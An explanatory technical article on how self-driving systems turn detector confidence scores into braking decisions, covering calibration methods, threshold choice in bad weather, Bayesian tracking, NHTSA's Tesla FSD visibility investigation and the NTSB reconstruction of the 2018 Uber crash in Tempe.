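# Detector confidence in self-driving control, and how a planner should handle missing or fake road signs

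## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into braking and steering

A self-driving car uses software to control its steering, throttle and brakes for part or all of a journey. It collects data from cameras, radar and often lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and returns them as a cloud of points. An object detector, nowadays a neural network, searches this data for vehicles, people, road signs and traffic lights. The detector gives each object it reports a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should be higher when the report is more likely to be correct.

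The software between the detector and the brakes determines whether it is sensible to treat that score as a driving instruction, such as braking for a stop sign at 0.9, braking a little at 0.5 and ignoring it at 0.2. The usual design is modular, a chain of separate programs that each work on the output of the one before. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) gives the common arrangement as perception, prediction, planning and control. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares two open-source systems, Tier IV's Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, and puts localization, the estimate of the car's own position, at the start of the chain. The main alternative is an end-to-end design, in which a single learned model goes from sensor data to a planned path.

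### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a stop sign stands at the corner. The front camera delivers a frame, a grid of colour values with no distances in it. The detector reduces the frame to a short list of boxes, each with a class ("stop sign") and a score. The rest of the picture is gone, including the branch that covers a corner of the sign. A score of 0.6 may come from the branch, from glare or from plain distance, and the later stages cannot tell which. (Whether reports scored 0.6 are in fact correct about 60% of the time is a matter of calibration, which needs its own test.)

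The software next discards any detection whose score is below the operating threshold, so the rest of the system never receives it. This is the first point at which the score changes what the car does, and it has this effect even if no later stage uses the score. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and the score rises as it approaches, passing 0.5 at 45 metres from the stop line and 0.7 at 30 metres. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a constant deceleration of v²/(2d), so the car needs 2.5 m/s² with the threshold at 0.5 and 3.75 m/s², or 50% more, with the threshold at 0.7.

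Detections that survive go to a tracker, which links them over time into a track, one lasting record per object. The tracker passes on a smoothed position and size and drops the individual frames, often together with their scores. *SoK* (2022), a study of the security of driving software, works through an example of this kind of pipeline for stop signs. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted position with a noisy new measurement, follows the sign through the image. The study tries two ways of estimating distance, either looking up the next junction on a stored map or calculating from the sign's apparent size and the standard size of stop signs. If the planner no longer has a track of the sign and the car is moving more slowly than its desired speed, the car accelerates. A run of low scores can therefore delay braking and, if it lasts long enough for the tracker to drop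 the sign, make the car speed up towards the junction.

Many systems also carry a prior map, which records lanes, signs and signals before the car arrives. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early Google project, mapped more than four thousand traffic lights in three dimensions so that the software could predict where a light would appear and which movements it controlled. In one variant of the *SoK* pipeline, the software fuses the detected stop sign with the sign on the map. The detector's confidence score can also affect how much weight such a fusion step gives to the camera. The score can matter a lot where the map is blank, but perhaps not at all where the map already has the sign. Because fusion produces a single answer, any disagreement between camera and map tends to be lost unless the output includes a field for it.

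The car must also predict where other road users at the junction are going, so its prediction stage turns their tracks into possible future paths. Shah and colleagues point out that most predictors ignore uncertainty from earlier stages. They compare two predictors that share the same core. Trajectron++ receives each road user's state, such as its position, while HAICU also receives the class probabilities. If the detector rates an object 55% cyclist and 45% pedestrian, HAICU receives both percentages. Of the two, only HAICU can therefore change its predicted path when those percentages shift, which can in turn change the car's plan.

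The planner turns all this into a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Apollo's planner as working in three layers. On every cycle, the planner selects one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. Each scene consists of stages (stop, creep forward, cruise through), and each stage runs a series of small tasks that calculate the trajectory. To decide whose turn it is at a stop sign, Apollo keeps a watch list of road users that reached the junction earlier and waits for them to leave, according to *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), another security study. An object gets on the list only if it is of a kind that can move, is in a lane with its own stop sign, and has stopped at the line. These are yes-or-no tests, so a confidence score can affect them only through earlier decisions about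 whether the object exists and what it is.

The controller, the last stage, compares the planned trajectory with the car's actual motion and issues steering, throttle and brake commands. For speed, both Autoware and Apollo offer a PID controller, which makes corrections based on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Apollo also has a combined speed and steering controller that uses model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly solving for the best sequence of commands over a short horizon. The trajectory doesn't include the reason for a stop, so the controller receives the same "zero speed at the line" for a stop sign as for a queue of traffic. A confidence score can reach the controller only if an engineer deliberately routes it around the planner.

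### Where the thresholds and stop rules sit in open software

Autoware's rule for stop lines uses the map and bypasses the detector. According to Autoware's *Stop Line*, the module starts when the map contains a stop line in the car's lane. It reads the line's position from the map, inserts a stopping point into the path with an allowance for the car's length, and sets the planned speed beyond that point to zero. Once the car has stood still for the required time, the module releases it. The adjustable parameters are distances and durations, such as the margin before the line, and none is a detector score. Mapmakers therefore carry much of the responsibility. Autoware's *Stop line*, a page of mapping requirements, warns them that a line alone will not stop the car. The mapper has to link it to a mapped stop sign, because the module uses only lines with that link. If *Map Elements*, the guide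 to a third-party map editor, is accurate, Apollo's maps similarly represent a stop sign only by its stop line and store no position for the sign itself.

So until someone updates the map, this Autoware module will not respond to a new sign, even if the camera captures it clearly, and will still stop the car for a sign that has been removed.

A stored map can't hold a traffic light's current colour, so Apollo has to recognise it. One network finds lights in the part of the image where they should be, and the software chooses among the candidates by detection score, position and shape. A second network then gives each chosen light a probability for each of black, red, yellow and green. According to Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the most probable colour becomes the light's status only if its probability is "large enough". If the first network finds no light, the status is "unknown".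 With a threshold of 0.5, for example, lights with red probabilities of 0.55 and 0.97 would both be passed on as "red".

openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai that works with many ordinary production cars, has used confidence in a more mixed way. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes how it combined camera and radar reports about the car ahead. Only the camera's reports came with a confidence value, so the two sensors could not compete on equal terms. openpilot's forward-collision warning, in the older planner code at *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, relied on repetition: it needed a count of predicted crashes above two, and a programmer's comment explains that the counter was there "because radar is glitchy".

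A later openpilot feature uses a probability to decide whether the car may accelerate. The driving model estimates how likely a human driver would be to press the accelerator at that moment. When this probability is low, as on the approach to a red light, the planner withholds acceleration even if the car is below its set speed. A copy of the project's test code at Qodo checks this with a simulated car that starts at 20 m/s with cruise control set to 20 m/s. The throttle probability falls from 1 to 0 within two seconds, and the test passes only if the car slows down. This probability describes a driver's action, unlike a detector's score, which also ranges from 0 to 1 but describes an object.

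### End-to-end models

According to a comment in that same test code, the throttle gate does not operate when openpilot drives end to end. *openpilot 0.9.0* introduced an "experimental mode" that planned speed with a model trained on human driving. With *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai replaced the hand-written planner behind that mode, though the standard mode kept a conventional rule for following the car ahead. In *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, the driving policy is a small network that works from the last two seconds of video. It learned by driving in a simulator, itself a neural network trained on 2.5 million minutes of recorded driving. The software still outputs lane lines, road edges and information about the car ahead, but uses them only for the display, except in a fallback that relies on the car ahead.

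Such a model may not have a stop-sign score. Without one, engineers have no threshold to set, and investigators have no log entry such as "stop sign, 0.42" to check after the car has rolled through a junction. The network's response may well vary with how faint or ambiguous a sign is, but that response is spread across its internal values, so nobody can read it directly.

Some developers have been adding readable outputs back. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added detection of stop signs and traffic lights to an end-to-end driving model and ran it on a Nissan Leaf (*Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection Development and Vehicle Testing*). NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super outputs named actions such as "yield" and "stop" along with its trajectories, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Developers then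 have to decide how the rest of the car should use these outputs.

### Assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a missed sign depend on whether a person is supervising. The standards body SAE International sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and must intervene when it errs. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) classifies openpilot as Level 2. At Level 4, the car must drive without relying on a person as long as it is within its permitted operating conditions. Jung and colleagues say Autoware and Apollo provide the technology for this level.

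An assistance system can recognise a sign correctly without responding to it. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) reports road tests of three cars, of which only a BMW correctly identified fixed stop signs, but it did not act on them. A higher detector confidence score would not have made the BMW brake, because braking for the sign was the driver's job.

A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it needs its own way of reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state for a car that cannot continue safely. Apollo has two suitable scenes, one that pulls over to the side of the road and one that stops in the current lane. In the example Kim and colleagues give, a driver triggers the emergency stop through the car's interface. In an empty car, the software must also detect when an emergency stop is needed.

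### Four answers to what the score should do

An engineer can connect a confidence score to the brakes in roughly four ways, and one car may use different ways for different functions.

The most direct way to use the detector's confidence score is to scale the control command by it. If the detector gives a stop sign a score of 0.6, the software applies 60% of the braking it would apply if the detection were certain.

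The score can also be compared with a fixed threshold, so that the car responds fully to any sign scoring above it and ignores the rest. Apollo uses this kind of rule for traffic-light colours. A simple system can base its whole route on a recognised sign. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student competition car that detected two right-turn-only signs from the start line and immediately re-planned its route to turn right.

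A third approach combines the score with other evidence to produce a belief, which is the system's probability that something is true. The planner then uses that probability to weigh the consequences of braking against those of not braking. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (2024) applies this to cruise control. An ensemble of networks estimates the gap to the car ahead as a mean and a standard deviation σ, and the controller must keep a minimum gap with a chosen probability. If the true gap follows a normal distribution and the chosen probability is 95%, the estimated gap has to exceed the minimum by 1.645σ. A standard deviation of 1 metre therefore adds 1.6 metres to the required gap, and one of 4 metres adds 6.6. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also run several plausible versions of the scene through the planner to test whether resolving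 an uncertainty would improve the plan. They argue that uncertainty about a distant object may not change the trajectory, while a confident mistake close to the car's path can make it unsafe.

The remaining option is to trigger emergency braking on simpler evidence than the detector's confidence score. Autoware's *Detection area element* is a planning rule with this kind of trigger. A mapper marks an area of road, and the rule stops the car at the associated line if lidar points or predicted objects appear inside it. Lidar points alone are enough, so the car doesn't have to classify the obstacle first. If the car is already too close to stop at its maximum deceleration, it continues through. Autoware calls this cut-off the pass judge point. The rule is part of the planner, so it fails if the planner fails. A strictly independent check is a second, simpler safety function that can brake the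 car without relying on the main detector's classes or scores.

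## What a confidence score means and how to check it

A threshold, a fusion step and a planner that weighs probabilities all depend on how often detections with a given score are correct, which can't be determined from the score alone. A rule that brakes for every stop sign reported at 0.6 is wrong 40% of the time if 60% of those signs are real, and 65% of the time if only 35% are.

### Where the score comes from

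A detector begins with many candidate objects and keeps a few. The camera and lidar detectors trained for *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) each consider 900 candidates per frame. For each candidate and class, such a detector computes a logit, a raw number that can take any value. The sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), maps the logit ℓ to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9. The score looks like a probability, but the sigmoid maps any number into that range.

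Training doesn't make a detector's confidence score a probability. The network learns from images labelled 1 if the sign is there and 0 if it isn't, so a sign half hidden by a branch is still labelled 1. As Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) explain in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, the usual training loss mainly rewards picking the right class, so networks tend towards extremely high or low scores. A detector can therefore rank its reports well from most to least reliable while its scores are all too high.

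Whether a detection counts as correct also depends on the rule used to judge it. On nuScenes, the urban driving dataset that Beemelmanns and colleagues used, a detection is correct if its centre lies within 2 metres of the real object's centre. Other tests require the detected box to overlap the real one. A planner that has to squeeze past a parked car needs a much stricter rule than 2 metres, and scores that are reliable under the 2-metre rule may not be reliable for that planner.

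### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores agree with frequencies, so that about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. To test this, an engineer runs the detector on labelled data, sorts the detections into bins by score, and compares each bin's average score with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |s_b − π_b|

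Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total, s_b is the bin's average score and π_b is the share of its detections that are correct. The following invented test has 1,000 detections, all scoring above an operating threshold of 0.5.

| Score bin | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
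| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0150 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. This detector is overconfident in every bin, but the ECE alone wouldn't show that, because it is the same whether scores are too high or too low by a given amount. The difference matters for a car because overconfidence in a stop sign leads to phantom braking (braking for a hazard that does not exist), while underconfidence leads to late braking.

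A useless detector can also have a low ECE. If half of its reports are correct and every report gets a score of 0.5, its calibration is perfect, but the score can't distinguish a real sign from a false one.

### Threshold first, then measurement

Detectors produce many weak candidates. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran the camera detector YOLOv8x on 21,831 road images and kept every detection that scored above 0.001, for a total of 3.34 million, or about 153 per image.

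Weak candidates like these can make a calibration test misleading. Suppose the detector produced the 1,000 detections in the table and another 9,000 below the threshold, with an average score of 0.05 and 5% of them correct. Those 9,000 are well calibrated, so including them cuts the ECE from 0.10 to 0.01, even though the planner still receives the same 1,000 overconfident detections. The engineer therefore has to choose the operating threshold first, discard the detections below it, and measure calibration on the rest. If the threshold changes later, the engineer has to repeat the measurement.

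One way to choose the threshold is to decide how many false alarms an engineer would accept to avoid one miss. Taylor and colleagues call this number λ. If a detection has probability p of being real, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it adds p misses, equivalent to λp false alarms. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.091 for λ = 10. The rule works only if p is calibrated near that threshold, so the calibration test matters most there.

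The next step is to split the results by distance, class and weather. Suppose a detector's reports at 0.8 are correct 95% of the time for near objects and 65% of the time for distant ones, with equal numbers of each. The combined figure is 80%, which matches the score, but the score is wrong for both groups, and the distant group matters more for gentle braking. Splitting also leaves fewer detections in each group, which makes the estimates less certain. With 50 independent detections in a group and 80% of them correct, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Frames of the same sign are not independent, so fifty frames of one stop sign provide much less evidence than fifty different signs.

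### Recalibration

Engineers can often correct the scores without retraining the detector. They fit a correction on one set of labelled data and test it on another. Beemelmanns and colleagues used 40% of the nuScenes validation data for fitting and 60% for testing.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67. The order of the detections stays the same, which is why *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva et al., 2025) describes the method as leaving accuracy unaffected. Scaling can still change what the car does, because if the operating threshold stays at 0.7, the detection that used to score 0.8 now disappears. To keep the same detections, the engineer has to convert the threshold as well, from 0.7 to 0.60.

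Isotonic regression instead fits a curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, requiring only that the curve never goes down. In the invented test above, it would change scores around 0.55 to 0.45 and scores around 0.95 to 0.90. It can fix errors that vary along the scale, which a single temperature can't, but it needs more data. In the lidar experiment, one shared isotonic curve had 330 parameters, and separate curves for the ten classes had 1,364 in total. Temperature scaling had one parameter when shared and ten when fitted separately for each class.

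Beemelmanns and colleagues then tested the corrections on the same scenes with simulated snow, fog and other damage to the sensor data, at three levels of severity. The camera tests also included motion blur, excess brightness and darkness, while the lidar tests included missing beams and misaligned data. They reported no results for rain. The table gives the calibration error in percent, averaged over classes and over operating thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

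| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, damaged data | Lidar, normal | Lidar, damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature, per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

The separate curves for each class helped most. On damaged data, their error rose to about two and a half times its normal value for the camera and almost four times for the lidar. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under such conditions, recalibrated detectors have error close to that of uncalibrated ones. Their results support this for the shared curve on the camera (12.0 against 13.0) but not for the class-specific curves, which kept much of their advantage. None of the ten nuScenes classes is a road sign, so a developer would have to repeat the test for signs.

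Running several networks and comparing their answers, as in the earlier cruise-control example, didn't help here. A group of six had errors of 9.1% and 16.0% on normal data, slightly higher than those of one uncorrected network. It also detected objects less accurately, partly because merging six sets of boxes is difficult in crowded scenes.

Beemelmanns and colleagues propose making the correction depend on how familiar each object looks. A second model learns what the detector's internal features look like for correct detections in the training data. At test time, the correction makes the score more conservative when an object's features are unusual. Adding this to the class-specific isotonic curves slightly reduced the average error on damaged data, from 7.4% to 7.2% for the camera and from 7.1% to 6.9% for the lidar. In fog, however, it increased the error from 5.9% to 6.9% for the camera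 and from 6.4% to 7.0% for the lidar. The benefit was clearer when the detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the camera's error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

### Good scores in bad weather

Even perfect recalibration changes only a detector's scores and doesn't help it find the signs it missed. Suppose a road has 100 signs. In clear weather the detector makes 100 reports with an average score of 0.9, and 90 are correct. In fog it makes 60 reports, still with an average score of 0.9, but only 36 are correct. Recalibration can lower the average score in fog to 0.6, which matches the fraction of reports that are correct, but the detector still finds only 36 of the 100 signs.

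Taylor and colleagues cite a real example of this, an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) on street images with simulated fog. Isotonic regression reduced the detector's location-aware calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

Taylor and colleagues also tested confidence thresholds in bad weather, using YOLOv8x on real photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. They set a limit of 20% on missed objects. With one threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. They then chose a threshold for each condition by conformal risk control, which takes the highest threshold whose miss rate on calibration images stays within a slightly tighter limit (for example, 19.4% instead of 20% with 128 calibration images). The separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with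 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

On a second dataset, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Meeting the 20% limit on missed objects at night led to far more false alarms, 43 to 117 per image. A car can't brake for each one, though combining evidence over many frames may remove some of them.

The 20% limit is guaranteed only on average, and only if new images resemble the calibration images. The guarantee also requires the car to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not recognize fog. Their project is at an early stage, before its final evaluation. One early result suggests that bad weather does not always make scores too high. Their calibrated probabilities, fitted on other road images, were too low in fog, where 17% of the detections with a probability near 9.1% were real.

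### A missed object has no score

Calibration tests use only the objects a detector reports. Oksuz and colleagues (2023), cited by Taylor and colleagues, trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, 13.2% of its reports were false, but it missed 58.1% of the objects. Recalibration could have made every reported score accurate without finding any of the missed objects.

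Lowering the threshold recovers only some of these objects. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching detection even at a threshold of 0.001.

A planner needs the probability that the road ahead is empty, which an ordinary detector does not provide. Riedlinger and colleagues point out that training treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background. The absence of a box therefore means only that no candidate passed the threshold. Multiplying the probabilities that each pixel is clear does not give the missing probability, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. For a region of 1,000 pixels that are each 99.9% likely to be clear, multiplication gives just 37%.

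Riedlinger and colleagues trained networks to estimate how densely object centres are likely to lie at each point in an image. Adding up this density over a region gives the expected number of centres there, N. If the centres follow a Poisson process, a standard statistical model, the probability that the region contains none is e^(−N). For example, if N is 0.05, that probability is about 95%.

The test used street scenes from German cities, with 50 random boxes in each image. For boxes of 1,000 pixels, one network's calibration error was 0.0029, compared with 0.2245 when the same kind of network classified pixels and multiplied the results. Two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, had an error of 0.9915, close to the maximum of 1. That figure probably reflects the multiplication more than the detectors' everyday performance.

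The 0.0029 error is less impressive than it looks, because object centres are rare. With 20 objects in one of these two-megapixel images, a 1,000-pixel box contains 0.01 centres on average, so a model that called every box 99% empty would also be well calibrated. A box that contains no centre can still cover half a pedestrian. When Riedlinger and colleagues required that the box touch no object, the error was 0.0842, which is the more relevant figure for driving. Their models also found objects less accurately than the two standard detectors, with average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% and 57%. Fog could also make these probabilities less reliable, because the model learns them from data just as a detector learns its scores.

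### Tesla's crashes in reduced visibility

A detector gives no score, not even a low one, to an object hidden by glare or fog, so a car needs another way to recognise that its perception has deteriorated. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has investigated whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can do this. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation opened in October 2024 and covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. At the time, NHTSA defined the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

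By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the definition to a failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. Its summary closing the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

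Tesla had a system for detecting degraded cameras, which it introduced when it began phasing out radar in 2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The defect is still an allegation. Nine crashes don't give a crash rate, and NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

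In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help with the first of these problems (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked how FSD identifies an obstructed view, for example through "confidence scores" or "sensor status monitoring", and which conditions it cannot recognise. Tesla must state how long FSD takes to recognise each condition and alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

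Those distances determine how early the warning must come. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop, so the warning has to come four seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. Braking alone takes 75 metres, so if fog cuts the detection range to 60 metres, the system has to respond to the fog before it detects the vehicle.

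## Building a belief that lasts longer than one camera frame

A detector's report describes a single camera frame. At ten frames a second, a stop sign's score can change slightly from frame to frame, and a frame or two each second may have no report. A planner that reacted to each frame would brake and release repeatedly, so it needs a belief based on all the evidence so far. To build that belief, the software has to group reports of the same object into a track and work out how far each new report should move the probability.

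### The life of a track

When a detection matches no existing track, the tracker opens a tentative one with a position, a size and a rough speed. It then predicts where the object should be in the next frame and looks for a detection close to that point. If several objects are close together, the tracker also has to match each detection to the right track, because a mistake gives one object the history of another.

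After a match, the Kalman filter weights the prediction and the new measurement by their reliability. Suppose the predicted distance to a sign is 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the measured distance is 43 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The measurement gets a weight of 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 42.4 metres. Its standard deviation is 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either input.

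Trackers commonly confirm a tentative track only after repeated matches, for example in three of five frames. openpilot's old crash counter was a crude version of this. Suppose a detector reports a real sign in 90% of frames and a false one at an empty spot in 5%, with every frame independent. The three-of-five rule then confirms the real sign 99.1% of the time and the false one 0.12% of the time. Confirmation takes at least 0.2 seconds from the first match, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres.

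A tracker deletes a track after a set number of frames without a match. With a limit of five, this detector would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a clearly visible sign in any given run of five frames. But a lorry that blocks the sign for two seconds causes twenty misses in a row, and the tracker deletes the track even though the sign is still there. A miss should therefore count only if the sensors had a clear view of where the object should be.

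### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule determines how much each report should change the belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the sign is there) / P(report if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. For a detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it is 0.9/0.05 = 18. If the odds start at 1 to 1, one detection raises them to 18 to 1, which is a belief of 18/19, or 0.947. A second independent detection raises the belief to 0.997, and a third raises it to 0.9998, or odds of 5,832 to 1.

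The belief also depends on the starting odds. If only one place in a thousand has a stop sign, the same three detections give a belief of 0.85.

A frame without a detection also changes the odds. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.95, so it divides them by 9.5. But if a lorry blocks the view, the camera will detect no sign whether or not one is there. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the belief should not change, which is why the tracker should ignore such misses when deleting tracks.

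Even calibrated detector scores must be converted before they enter this calculation, because a calibrated score already reflects how common real signs were among the detections used for calibration. Suppose 20% of those detections were real, which is odds of 1 to 4. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the detection raised the odds by a factor of 16. The software should multiply its current odds by 16 and base the starting odds on the car's current location. If it multiplied by the score's own odds in every frame, it would count the 20% again each time.

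### Why ten frames are not ten witnesses

The belief of 0.9998 depends on the three detections being independent. If they are fully correlated, the second and third were certain to follow from the first, so they add no evidence and the belief stays at 0.947. The chance of being wrong is then 1 in 19 instead of 1 in 5,833.

Successive frames provide little independent evidence because the network processes almost the same image each time. At 15 m/s and ten frames a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between frames, so a sign 45 metres away grows by about 3% in the image. The sun is in the same place, and a branch covering one corner of the sign still covers it. If the detector mistakes a red shop sign for a stop sign in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

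An engineer can measure this on labelled drives by counting how often a false detection follows another false detection of the same object. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% overall but 80% in the frame after a false alarm. Suppose also that a detector that has just found a real sign has a 95% chance of finding it again in the next frame. The second detection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, instead of 18. If the third has the same ratio, three detections give a belief of 0.962.

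The three-of-five rule has the same weakness, because its 0.12% figure also holds only if the frames are independent. More frames of the same view won't fix this, and evidence with different causes of error helps more. Examples are a view from much closer, a lidar return from a flat plate at the right height, or other cars stopping at the line. Different sensors can still fail together, since fog affects both cameras and lidar.

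### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's recorded data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

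| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
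| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert, plan for gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at 71 km/h at the first detection and hit her at 63 km/h. It had slowed slightly before the emergency for a planned right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

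### The tracking fault

Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in time, about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not measure her velocity. The system treated objects classified as "other" as stationary, and it often did the same with newly classified vehicles and bicycles.

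A person walking at 1.4 m/s takes about three seconds to cross a 4.1-metre lane, the width of the lanes there. That is the time between the 4.2-second and 1.2-second rows of the table. The lidar recorded her changing position throughout, but the system never predicted that she would continue across the road.

Uncertainty about the class label was no reason to discard her motion. A person pushing a bicycle can resemble either a pedestrian or a cyclist, and small shifts in the class probabilities can change which class ranks highest. The evidence that a solid object was there and moving sideways did not depend on the label. A track should keep separate estimates of whether an object exists, how it is moving and what it is, so that doubt about the class does not erase the motion estimate.

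Keeping the history might not have been enough, because Uber's system also assigned goals to objects according to their class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of following the lane, which is why the prediction changed to "along the left lane" whenever the class held steady for a moment. The design also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system could predict such a crossing from observed velocities, but only for someone it continually classified as a pedestrian, which never happened here.

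After the crash, Uber changed both parts of the prediction. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. This is a weak test of motion history because the new software also classified her correctly, and Uber ran the simulation itself.

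### The braking fault

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the car didn't alert the operator that the second had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. Braking for a false alarm can cause harm, but the delay applied when the car had the least time left to avoid a collision.

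When the suppression ended, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. If not, it was designed to issue an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, and not to use maximum braking only to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds roughly show how much each fault mattered. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have avoided the pedestrian by braking at least 2.2 seconds or so before impact. The tracking fault wasted the 3.4 seconds before that point. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only 22 metres remained, and the car covered nearly 19 of them during the one second when the system suppressed braking.

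Removing the suppression alone would have helped only a little. If the car had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. Neither estimate includes the slight slowing already under way.

Uber also removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At the speeds driven in Tempe, false alarms might have been more common.

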